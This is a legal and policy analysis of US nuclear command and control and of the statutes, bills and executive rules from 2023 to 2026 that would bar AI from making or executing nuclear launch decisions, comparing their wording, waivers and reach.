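# Congress's Power to Bar AI from Nuclear Launch Decisions, and How Far Funding Limits Hold

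## How a US nuclear launch is ordered, and which human-control rules are only policy

In the United States, only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons. Executive branch policy also says that a person, not a computer, will make that choice. But the military plans to use artificial intelligence (AI) in the systems that surround the decision, and a President or Secretary of Defense can, without anyone else's approval, replace most of the documents that keep a human in charge. Members of Congress have therefore proposed writing this policy into statute, often as a ban on spending. Whether Congress may do so is a constitutional question, while whether a spending ban would hold against a later administration that disliked it depends mostly on budget law.

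The launch decision is the choice to use a nuclear weapon, as distinct from the advice the President hears beforehand and the steps crews take afterwards. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which the military detects an attack and a President orders a launch and has crews carry it out. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that NC3 includes 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, and a Congressional Budget Office projection that sustaining and modernizing them will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a patchwork that grew over decades under the competing demands that an order from the President must always get through and that no weapon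 may ever go off without one.

### From warning to launch

A launch in response to an attack would start with satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of liftoff. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile in flight. According to the Congressional Research Service, the warning system that collates this data draws on two independent sources that work by different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so a fault in one kind of sensor should not by itself be mistaken for an attack.

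Officers then convene a series of scripted conference calls. Hays (2026) traces these calls through an imagined Russian first strike in *On the Precipice*, a study of NC3 for the Federation of American Scientists. In the first calls, participants assess the warning data. If the signs of a launch grow stronger, they hold a missile attack conference to confirm the details and coordinate the response, then a final conference to oversee the sending of any order. Secure lines connect the President, the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the command center in the Pentagon and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command that runs the nuclear forces.

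The President hears an assessment of the attack and a set of options. A military aide who is always close by carries the "football", a case that holds prepared war plans and communications equipment. The President can pick one of these plans or, if there is time, ask STRATCOM for another. To give the order, the President reads out codes from a card known as the "biscuit", which only verify the President's identity.

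A missile from Russian territory would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that. Some analysts, cited in a separate Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority, estimate that the President would have less than 10 minutes to decide after subtracting the mechanical and administrative steps. But the United States has never renounced first use, so a President could also order a strike with no missile in the air. A President under attack could also wait, since US submarines would probably survive to retaliate later. The argument that software must speed up the process is therefore strongest for prompt retaliation against a large missile attack, and much weaker in other cases.

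After the President gives the order, the Pentagon's command center works with STRATCOM to turn it into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code. The message goes out by several routes at once. Aircraft trailing long antennas transmit it to submerged submarines by very low frequency radio, which penetrates seawater. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold. Two authorized people must each confirm and act, and no single person knows enough to complete the critical steps alone. Most US weapons also carry permissive action links, electronic locks that keep the weapon from arming without an authenticated code. Hays notes that the locks' designers meant them to slow the process and leave room for human oversight. After this point, commanders can still recall a bomber, but they cannot recall or disable an intercontinental missile.

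If an attack destroyed the command centers on the ground, a general or admiral aboard an airborne command post could direct nuclear operations under classified procedures for passing authority down. This arrangement has precedents in the Cold War, when Presidents gave commanders authority in advance.

### One person decides

The two-person rule that governs a missile crew does not apply to the President. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress to order a launch, and neither can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in a 2021 memorandum that the Chairman is part of the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the chain of command. The Chairman would help authenticate the order and make sure the President was fully informed.

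One partial qualification is that service members are required to obey only lawful orders. The law of armed conflict requires a strike to be necessary and proportionate and to distinguish military targets from civilians. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and perhaps a changed order, rather than a refusal.

The source of the President's sole authority to order a launch is not fully settled. The Congressional Research Service calls the authority inherent in the constitutional role of Commander in Chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it largely to policy tradition, beginning with a 1948 National Security Council paper, NSC-30, which left the decision to the President. The Defense Department reaffirmed that policy in a 2024 report to Congress on nuclear employment strategy. The two accounts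 can both be true, since officials often cite the constitutional role as the legal basis for the tradition. The difference matters for legislation because Congress has much more room to regulate a practice that rests on policy than a power that the Constitution gives to the President alone.

An AI rule requiring that "a human decides" therefore leaves the decision to one human, the President. People further down the chain of command can catch a forged order, but they have no authority to reject a genuine one, even if they think the President was misled.

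### Where AI comes in

Computers have been part of this system from the beginning. Air defense computers processed radar data in the 1950s, and by the 1970s warning satellites used automated recognition to separate missile plumes from background clutter. Officials now propose adding modern machine learning, and their public statements are fairly consistent about where it would be used.

General Anthony Cotton, then commander of U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making." He asked for data scientists and for AI platforms at several levels of classification, and saw opportunities to bring AI into "the nuclear systems architecture." He said AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Cotton was describing plans, and he named no system already in service. Hays reported in January 2026 that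 STRATCOM had begun to explore such uses, but that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3).

AI will probably be used first in the steps before a decision reaches the President. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* expects it first in early-warning sensors and in decision support, meaning software that sorts data, assesses warnings or proposes options while a person makes the choice. Hays describes work on distinguishing real missiles from space debris or solar reflections, and Missile Defense Agency experiments with algorithms that pick out trajectories in a cluttered sky. Other candidates are tools that model how an adversary might react and software that reroutes communications around jamming. The Pentagon's large programs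 for linking sensors to weapons with AI are for conventional war, though Hays thinks much of their technology would carry over to nuclear systems. The Pentagon classifies its rules for certifying nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, so outsiders must rely mostly on statements like these.

None of this lets a machine decide to launch, but it does affect what the decision is based on. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that agreement on who makes the final choice draws attention away from the harder problem that AI elsewhere in the system may give leaders false confidence in what they are told. A President who has a few minutes to consider a warning filtered by software and options ranked by software still formally makes the decision, but may have less room for independent judgment. The executive branch's own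 rules differ in how far they address this problem.

### The executive branch's rules

The policy is usually called "human in the loop", meaning that a process cannot go forward unless a person acts. Congress endorsed something close to this as a statement of policy in section 1638 of a defense act passed in late 2024. The executive branch made the other main rules itself.

| Document | What it covers | Who can change it | Standing |
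|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the President's nuclear decisions | The President and the Defense Department, in a new review | Latest review as of January 2026 |
| National Security Memorandum-25 and its framework, October 2024 | Uses of AI by national security agencies, nuclear ones included | Any President | Rescinded 5 June 2026 |
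| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Either government, by ceasing to honor it | Never legally binding |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Autonomy in weapon systems generally | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense | President ordered an update, due 3 September 2026 |

The 2022 review has the broadest wording. In it, the Biden administration promised to keep a person involved in every action "critical to informing and executing" a President's decision to start or end nuclear use. On its face, that covers far more than the launch decision, including the sensors and briefing that inform it and the crews who carry it out, though how much more depends on the word "critical". Cotton repeated the promise almost word for word in March 2025, two months into President Trump's second term, which is decent evidence that the policy survived the change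 of administration. Still, the policy could end without being repealed, because posture reviews are periodic and each new one replaces the last.

The Biden–Xi statement is narrower. At their meeting in November 2024, the US and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not machines, should keep control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons," but they did not address warning or advice. Cortino and Murphy point out that no legal framework requires any nuclear-armed state to keep a human in the loop. A President who departed from the statement would do some harm to relations with Beijing and with allies, but would not break any law.

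National Security Memorandum-25 came closest to a prohibition. President Biden issued it in October 2024 with a framework that listed forbidden uses of AI, including removing the human from the President's nuclear decisions. Trump revoked it on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance", which, most naturally read, includes the framework. The new memorandum is about adopting AI faster across the military and the intelligence agencies, and it does not mention nuclear weapons. It therefore ended a written ban on one nuclear use of AI as a side effect, with no vote and no public argument about the nuclear question.

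Reading this as permission would go too far. The memorandum requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, which is hard to reconcile with a machine giving orders. The 2022 wording also did not depend on the memorandum that Trump revoked. But the new requirements are general, and under a closing clause the memorandum creates no right that anyone could enforce in court. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) regards the memorandum's assurances about civil liberties as lip service. That criticism concerns surveillance and rights more than nuclear command, but the complaint about general assurances applies to both.

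The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets policy for weapons with autonomous and semi-autonomous functions. It mainly requires certain proposed weapons to go through a review by senior officials. It does not ban "killer robots" or require a human to approve each strike, though many people believe it does one or the other. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained this about the original 2012 version, which did not contain the phrase "human in the loop". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the current version because specific high-level officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need." As of 2019, according to a Pentagon spokesperson, no weapon had yet had to go through it.

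The directive would also be poorly suited to a nuclear rule because it covers weapons, and people make the launch decision far from the weapon, using screens and secure lines. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself, and that this would require a new definition. If that is correct, the existing definition probably wouldn't cover a tool that advised the President on a nuclear strike.

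In the June memorandum, Trump gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities." The memorandum does not require the update to address nuclear weapons, so any nuclear rule in it would be the Pentagon's choice. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days. If officials wrote new guidance on AI and nuclear command, they would be at least as likely to put it in that annex as in a public directive, and most of Congress would have trouble checking it there.

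The annual review deserves more attention than the deadline, because a text that comes up for revision every year is much less stable. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it once, in 2023. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), said that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise such directives without going to Congress.

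The Pentagon says it does not want AI to make launch decisions. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control* records that in February 2026 a senior defense official told *The Washington Post* that it "remains the Department's policy" to have a human in the loop on the use of nuclear weapons. There is no good reason to doubt this, since it matches what Cotton told the Senate and no public official has argued for the opposite. But an unnamed official's remark to a newspaper is a weak guarantee for a rule this important, and it came four months before the June memorandum. The case for a statute holds even if no one in the present administration wants an automated launch, because a future administration could change the policy as easily as this one revoked Biden's memorandum.

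### How Congress writes limits

Congress could use several kinds of legislation, including authorization and appropriations acts. An authorization act sets up or continues programs and makes policy for them, but normally provides no money. The main one for the military is the yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The fiscal year 2024 NDAA, for example, created a unified budget program for nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) and required a yearly assessment of its funding. An appropriations act lets agencies draw money from the Treasury for stated purposes and periods, such as money for the Air Force to build a successor to its airborne command post.

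A funding limit is a clause that bars spending any money, or money from a named source, on a stated purpose. In a recent NC3 example from the Congressional Research Service, section 154 of the fiscal year 2026 NDAA held back certain Air Force funds until the Air Force reported on how it planned to acquire a new airborne command post. Funding limits can therefore appear in authorization acts as well as appropriations acts, and Congress can use them temporarily to obtain a report. A funding limit on AI might bar the Defense Department from spending money from the act on a system that makes launch decisions.

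A direct prohibition forbids the conduct itself, regardless of how it is funded. The equivalent clause would bar federal officials from allowing an AI system to make a launch decision.

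## What Congress has enacted and proposed on AI and nuclear launch

Members of Congress have proposed both funding limits and direct prohibitions. Their first bill on AI and nuclear launch, in 2023, was a funding limit, and it died in committee. In December 2024 Congress enacted a statement of policy that neither limits funding nor prohibits anything. The main bills of 2026 are direct prohibitions, and in June a Senate committee put one into its draft of the fiscal year 2027 NDAA. These texts also differ in whom they bind and what exceptions they allow.

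### The spending ban of 2023

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023) on 26 April 2023. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, cosponsored the House bill, H.R. 2894. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts sponsored the Senate version, S. 1394.

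The operative section is a funding limit that would have barred anyone from spending federal money to have an autonomous weapons system launch a nuclear weapon, or select or engage targets for a launch, unless the system was under "meaningful human control." The section names no official, so it would have applied to anyone who commits or pays out federal funds, in the Energy Department as well as the Pentagon. That is a broader group than any of the other proposals would have bound. It covered money made available "for any fiscal year," while many funding limits cover a single year, and it had no waiver.

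A separate section contains the statement that a decision to launch a nuclear weapon "should not be made by artificial intelligence," but this is only a sense of Congress, a formal opinion with no legal force. The spending section relies on the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapons system and does not mention AI. That wording affects what the ban would have covered.

The sponsors presented the bill as putting existing policy into law. Its findings quote the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's promise to keep a human in the loop. They also cite the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, which recommended that the United States "clearly and publicly affirm" that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The bill's permanent spending ban went a good deal further than the commission's proposal, which called for that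 affirmation and similar commitments from Russia and China.

Neither bill left committee, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The House version had gone to the Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees. Some reports wrongly say that the act passed, and they may be confusing it with the policy statement that Congress enacted a few weeks before the bills lapsed.

### The policy statement of 2024

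That statement is in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* (U.S. Congress), part of that year's defense authorization act. Subsection (a) is another sense of Congress, and most of it favors AI. It describes opportunities for AI in early warning, secure communications, war planning and the modeling of stockpiled weapons, then calls for "particular care" to ensure that AI does not expose the country's most critical strategic assets to compromise.

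Subsection (b) declares it the policy of the United States that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It mentions the working of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons.

This provision is law, but it creates no enforceable duty. A statutory duty must require or forbid some act by a particular person or agency. Subsection (b) names no official or agency, and its "should not" only expresses a preference. Drafters who mean to bind an official write "shall" or "may not", as in the 2026 bills. The test is also a matter of judgment, so a Pentagon lawyer who wanted to approve an automated launch system could conclude that it was reliable enough not to "compromise" anything.

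Congress also attached no consequence to the subsection, which requires no report or certification and withholds no money. Courts generally use declarations of this kind to help interpret other provisions that are unclear, and seldom treat them as a source of obligations. AGORA, a public database of AI laws that includes the section, overstates its effect by summarizing it as a text that "requires" AI not to compromise nuclear safeguards.

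The statement still has some value, although no one could use it to stop an administration from automating the launch decision. A President cannot revoke it by memorandum, so it outlasted the Biden framework that Trump rescinded in June 2026. Members of Congress can cite it when they question the commander of STRATCOM. An administration that openly automated the launch decision would depart from a policy in statute and face pressure to explain why.

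### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, revived the subject in early 2026. Pentagon officials wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic kept both conditions, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in late February that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defense contractors.

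The dispute concerned two other uses, but the phrase "any lawful purpose" makes it relevant to nuclear launch. If no statute forbids AI from launching a nuclear weapon, a contract that allows any lawful use does not rule it out, and the only remaining barrier is the Pentagon's own policy. A supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard because the Pentagon can buy from a competitor. Members of Congress had the same reason to legislate whether they objected to a company's terms of service setting the limits or agreed with the company.

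The timing and content of the first bill fit this account. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced it on 17 March, less than three weeks after Hegseth's announcement. Two of its three prohibitions, on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, closely match Anthropic's conditions, and the third covers nuclear launch. The bill does not mention the company, and Markey and Lieu had proposed a nuclear rule three years earlier. So the dispute probably explains why a nuclear ban had a chance of advancing in 2026 more than where the idea came from.

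It also explains why the nuclear clause has, since March 2026, usually been one item in a larger package on military AI, whereas Lieu's bill covered only nuclear weapons. The other items in these packages are more contentious. A clause that would never get floor time by itself can get it as part of a package, but it can also fail if the package does.

### Three Senate bills

Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 4113, would prohibit the Department of Defense from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon." The prohibition is direct and has no end date. Because it binds the whole department, it would cover an officer at STRATCOM as plainly as it would the Secretary.

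The bill would let the Secretary waive paragraph (b)(3), its prohibition on autonomous weapons that use lethal force without appropriate human judgment, but not the nuclear ban in paragraph (b)(1). The Secretary would have to issue the waiver personally, and it could last up to a year at a time. The Secretary would also have to certify to Congress that extraordinary national security circumstances required the waiver, and that the system was no more likely to go against a commander's intent than trained people doing the same work. Slotkin evidently accepted that the Pentagon might someday have good reason to field an autonomous weapon under looser rules, but made no such allowance for nuclear launch.

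Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 2 June. Her bill also forbids the conduct directly and binds the department. It covers more, because it would bar AI from selecting targets for nuclear weapons as well as from executing a launch. The ban is in Section 6, and that section's exceptions for certain autonomous weapons do not extend to the nuclear clause.

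Another part of Gillibrand's bill is in tension with the ban because it provides a way to approve AI for nuclear launch. Section 3 would have the Secretary designate some uses of AI as "high-consequence", and the first use on the list is AI that selects nuclear targets or executes a nuclear launch. Before the military deployed a high-consequence system, an official ranking no lower than an under secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve it in writing after testing and legal review. The Secretary would normally notify the armed services committees 15 days ahead, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

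The bill would therefore set up an approval process for something it prohibits three sections later. The ban should probably prevail, since section 3 sets minimum conditions for approval and does not authorize any particular use. An administration could still argue that the approval process allows exceptions to the ban, and that argument would be stronger than any available under Slotkin's shorter text.

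Section 3 may still be the most useful part of the bill for regulating decision-support tools. Gillibrand's definition of a high-consequence use includes "any use relating to nuclear command, control, and communications". Warning software, or a tool that ranked the President's options, could then face requirements for testing, record-keeping and fallback procedures without being banned. The effect would depend largely on how the Secretary made the designations. Slotkin's bill has no comparable provision.

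The last and most important of the three is the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 4707, which Senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced on 8 June. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Coons is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the defense appropriations bill. Their bill would add a section 4577 to title 10 of the US Code, the permanent body of law on the armed forces. The nuclear ban, in subsection (e), would remain in force until Congress repealed it.

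The bill would mainly make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, under human oversight, and turn much of the review process in Directive 3000.09 into statute. Subsection (e) would also forbid three uses, listed in the same order and much the same words as in Slotkin's bill. The first is "the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon." Slotkin's bill did not advance on its own, but much of its language seems to have moved into this one.

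The ban in the Coons–Reed bill is weaker than it looks, partly because of whom it binds. The clause provides that "the Secretary may not use" AI for the launch decision, but only the President can make that decision. Read literally, the clause stops the Secretary from delegating to a machine a decision the Secretary has no authority to make.

A more sensible reading is that the Secretary may not build, buy or operate a system for that purpose, directly or through subordinates. Title 10 often addresses the Secretary when Congress means the whole department. This reading would also give the ban real effect, because the Pentagon runs the sensors, command posts and missiles that an automated launch would need. A lawyer defending such a system could still argue that the President was the one using it, though Slotkin's wording, which binds the department, leaves less room for that argument. None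 of the three bans addresses the President by name.

The other feature is the ban's opening phrase, "except as may be provided in another statute." Any Congress can override what an earlier one enacted, but courts are normally reluctant to find that a later law has repealed an earlier one by implication, and they look for a clear conflict between the two. The phrase makes the ban easier to avoid, because an administration would only have to show that some other statute provided for the use, not that Congress meant to repeal the ban. A loosely worded authorization for a new NC3 program might be enough for the administration's own lawyers.

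The bill's other exceptions do not lift the ban in subsection (e). Subsection (d) exempts ten categories, such as mines, unarmed platforms and some defensive weapons, only from the general policy and the review requirements. A separate waiver would let an under secretary postpone an updated legal review during a real-world conflict. One of the ten categories matters for nuclear systems because it exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems" from review. Software that assessed warnings for the President might well qualify. The bill would then forbid AI to make the launch decision but exempt the software behind the President's briefing from its review process.

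### The Senate committee's prohibition

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal year 2027 NDAA on 10 June, two days after Coons and Reed introduced their bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's language largely follows their bill, and that the Republican majority accepted it into the base text. The members had presumably settled most of it beforehand, since two days is too short for a committee to work through a bill of that length from scratch.

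The ban's acceptance into the base text is a better sign for it than a narrow vote on an amendment would have been. It suggests that Republicans on the committee did not see a rule against AI launch decisions as partisan or as a threat to the President's authority. But they accepted it as part of a framework that directs the Pentagon to use as much AI as it practicably can, and their support for the framework may be weak evidence of how hard they would fight for the ban itself.

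According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text would prohibit the use of autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." The Coons–Reed ban does not include the words "or detonation," so the committee seems to have widened it slightly. The committee did not adopt Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting. The Association describes the prohibition as categorical, but that does not prove the committee removed the exception for other statutes.

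The committee reported its bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 15 June. Section 1647, on policy and guidance for autonomous weapons and the acquisition of AI, has the same heading as the main section of the Coons–Reed bill and is the most likely to contain the ban. Section 1651 concerns guidance and a "prohibition on use of certain artificial intelligence", and section 1653 would set requirements for human oversight of the use of force.

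Section 1653 appears to come from Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona. Cronkite News reported in June 2026 that he added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The committee text would require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. This language could apply to a nuclear strike, since that is a use of force, but it is much less definite than a ban on a specific act.

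The committee chose to prohibit conduct rather than limit funding in its provision on AI launch decisions, though it used funding limits elsewhere in the same bill. Four sections would extend existing bans on using funds to move detainees out of Guantánamo Bay, house them in the United States or close the base. Section 136 would withhold money until the Air Force reports on its plans for a new airborne command post, much as Congress did the year before. The main bills of 2026 do not appear to include a spending ban on AI launch decisions like the one Lieu proposed in 2023.

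The table compares the texts. "None" in the fourth column means the text gives no official the power to waive the rule.

| Text | Legal form | Whom it binds | Waiver or exception | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 2894 and S. 1394 (2023) | Funding limit | Anyone spending federal money | None | Lapsed in committee, January 2025 |
| Section 1638(b), fiscal 2025 NDAA | Statement of policy | No one | None, and no duty to waive | Law since December 2024 |
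| S. 4113, Slotkin (2026) | Direct prohibition | Department of Defense | Waiver for autonomous weapons only | Referred to committee |
| S. 4656, Gillibrand (2026) | Direct prohibition | Department of Defense | Exceptions for autonomous weapons do not reach the ban | Referred to committee; targeting ban not adopted |
| S. 4707, Coons–Reed (2026) | Direct prohibition, codified | Secretary of Defense | Yields to other statutes | Largely absorbed into S. 4784 |
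| S. 4784, Senate committee (2026) | Direct prohibition | Probably the Secretary, as in Coons–Reed | Exception for other statutes may remain | Reported 15 June 2026 |

### The House bill and the negotiated text

The House Armed Services Committee approved H.R. 8800, the House version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June (Salem, 2026, *Fiscal '27 NDAA passes HASC, heads to House floor*). Coons and Reed introduced their bill four days later, so the committee could not have copied the ban from that bill. Members could have added a similar ban on the floor, but no equivalent clause in H.R. 8800 is confirmed.

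The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* promotes the bill with fact sheets on subjects such as innovation, strategic deterrence and "Restoring the Warrior Ethos". None of their titles concerns limits on AI. This suggests that the House majority was not promoting a prohibition, but the evidence is weak because a one-line provision would probably not get its own fact sheet.

When the two chambers' defense bills differ, senior members negotiate a single text for both to pass. Outside groups were still trying to influence that text in the autumn. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include "robust guardrails" in the final act, which suggests the matter was not yet settled.

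The negotiated bill is the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its text is dated 8 December 2026, when it still needed votes in both chambers and the President's signature to become law. Whether the AI ban survived the negotiations is unconfirmed, as are its section number and exact wording if it did. The last confirmed version is the one the Senate committee approved in June.

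Inclusion in the Senate committee's draft did not guarantee a provision a place in the negotiated bill. Negotiators kept the Senate's sections on the Pentagon's research security program and its science and innovation board, but the bill's procurement sections contain no counterpart to the Senate's limit on Air Force money for the airborne command post. The ban on AI launch decisions would have been easy to keep because it costs nothing and matches what the Pentagon says is already its policy. But it was in the same section as a long set of testing and review requirements that the Pentagon had more reason to resist, and negotiators could have cut or softened the whole section. They could also have turned the ban into another statement of policy, like the one in the fiscal 2025 act.

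If negotiators kept the ban and the President signs the act, it will be the first law to forbid the Pentagon to let AI make a launch decision, most likely in a new section of title 10. If they dropped the ban, section 1638(b) remains the law, and the sponsors would have to introduce the ban again because unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

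## What counts as AI making a launch decision

The sponsors of these texts all wanted to stop a machine from starting a nuclear war, but they described the forbidden act in different words. Almost any of the wordings would create legal obstacles to a computer that launched missiles entirely by itself, but whether a rule applies to the systems the Pentagon is more likely to build often depends on its wording.

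### Four roles for a machine

A machine advises when it gives a person information to consider before choosing, such as a warning that missiles are in the air or a ranked list of options. It chooses targets when it determines what a weapon will hit, whether years ahead in a war plan or minutes before launch. It makes the launch decision when its output is enough to launch the weapons without a further choice by a person. It executes when it carries out a choice someone has already made, for example by encoding the order, transmitting it or firing the missile.

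These roles are harder to separate in practice than on paper. Every strike option includes targets, so software that drafts the options makes part of the choice. Software that only gives advice can also effectively make the decision, without any change to the software, if the person who receives the advice stops weighing it.

### The words in each text

Lieu's 2023 bill relies on two definitions. It takes "autonomous weapons system" from Directive 3000.09, which uses the term for weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets on their own. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the directive's categories depend mainly on the human operator's role in targeting. The bill would still allow such a system under "meaningful human control", defined as human control of the selection and engagement of targets and of "the time, location, and manner of use." No other text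 specifies what the human must control in this much detail. *Can Congress Bar Fully Autonomous Nuclear Command and Control?* (Deeks and Waxman, 2023) points out that the limit would apply even after an enemy had struck first.

The policy statement in section 1638 refers to "positive human actions" only in the execution of the President's decisions. It does not specify who or what makes those decisions, presumably because the drafters assumed the President would. Supporters have described the provision more broadly. Encode, an advocacy group, helped develop it, and the group's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* presents it as allowing AI in early warning while keeping human judgment over the use of nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* summarizes it as requiring "meaningful human control", a phrase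 the policy statement does not contain.

Senator Slotkin's bill would forbid the Pentagon to use AI for "the execution of launching or detonating" a nuclear weapon. Read literally, those words describe the step after the decision. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Slotkin's office, states a broader aim, arguing that some command decisions are too consequential for machines, however good the software is. In a statement from her office, Slotkin promised that "a human is on the switch", which is closer to the bill's wording. A lawyer could argue that the ban would not cover a computer that decided to launch and passed the order to human crews. Including the word "decision" in the bill would have prevented this argument, though it is weak because issuing the order is a natural part of executing a launch.

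Gillibrand's bill has nearly the same execution clause and adds "the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon." The Coons–Reed bill addresses "the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon", and the Arms Control Association quotes the Senate committee's version as covering a decision to initiate "the launch or detonation." Both restrict "autonomy" as well as AI, and define autonomy to include a capability that merely makes a system's action automatic. That definition would cover even a mechanical trigger. The restriction would not cover an ordinary warhead fuze, which also works automatically, because a fuze only carries out a decision.

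Another 2026 proposal, the HALO Act, would prohibit "removing humans from decisions involving nuclear weapons employment", according to MeriTalk. This wording would require a person to be involved in the decision but does not specify what that person must do.

### Five cases

The table applies the main texts to five cases. "Disputed" means a government lawyer could defend either answer. Section 1638 states a policy but forbids nothing, so its column shows only whether each case fits that policy. No court has interpreted these phrases, and the entries are readings of the text.

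| Case | 2023 bill | Section 1638(b) | Slotkin | Gillibrand | Coons–Reed and Senate committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed approval: an AI warning system reports an attack, and a President with minutes to act approves its only recommended option | Allowed | Fits | Allowed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Targeting: a person orders a strike, and an AI then picks the targets | Disputed | Fits | Allowed | Barred | Allowed |
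| Launch message: software assembles and sends the order | Allowed | Disputed | Barred if the software is AI | Barred if the software is AI | Allowed |
| Advance order: a President orders that a system fire if an attack destroys the leadership | Disputed | Conflicts | Barred if the trigger is AI | Barred if the trigger is AI | Disputed |
| Veto: an AI can block a launch but cannot start one | Allowed | Fits | Disputed | Disputed | Allowed |

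No text in the table bars all five cases, and the texts differ on every case. Slotkin's wording is strict about sending the message but lenient about the advice that led to it. The Coons–Reed wording permits sending the message but leaves at least some doubt about whether the advice is allowed.

### Launch messages, targets and vetoes

A ban on AI "decisions" would not cover the seemingly clerical step of sending a launch message, because the President has already decided. But an error at this step could be catastrophic, because crews can check that a message is authentic but not that it matches what the President chose. If software encoded the wrong war plan, crews would carry out a strike that nobody had ordered.

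The execution bans in the Slotkin and Gillibrand bills would apply only if the software counted as AI. Both bills use the definition in a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That definition probably covers a model that composes the message but not an encoder that follows fixed rules. Section 1638 is also unclear here, because it does not specify how many of the present human steps in execution AI may replace. Some human action would remain, since missile crews would still have to act.

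Gillibrand's bill differs most from the others on targeting. If a President orders a limited strike but lets software choose the targets, that choice largely determines how many people die and whether the enemy sees the strike as limited. The 2023 bill also mentions target selection, but only by an autonomous weapons system, a term that probably excludes software at a headquarters. The bill uses the directive's definition as it stood on the day of enactment, so the ban would cover such software only if the Pentagon had adopted the broader definition that CSIS favors before then.

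A ban can forbid too much if it covers an AI that can only veto a launch. Hays describes the "always/never rule" of nuclear command, under which weapons must always work when the President orders their use and must never work otherwise. An AI with only a veto might fail the "always" requirement by blocking a genuine order. It could not cause an unauthorized launch, and it might prevent one by catching a forged message.

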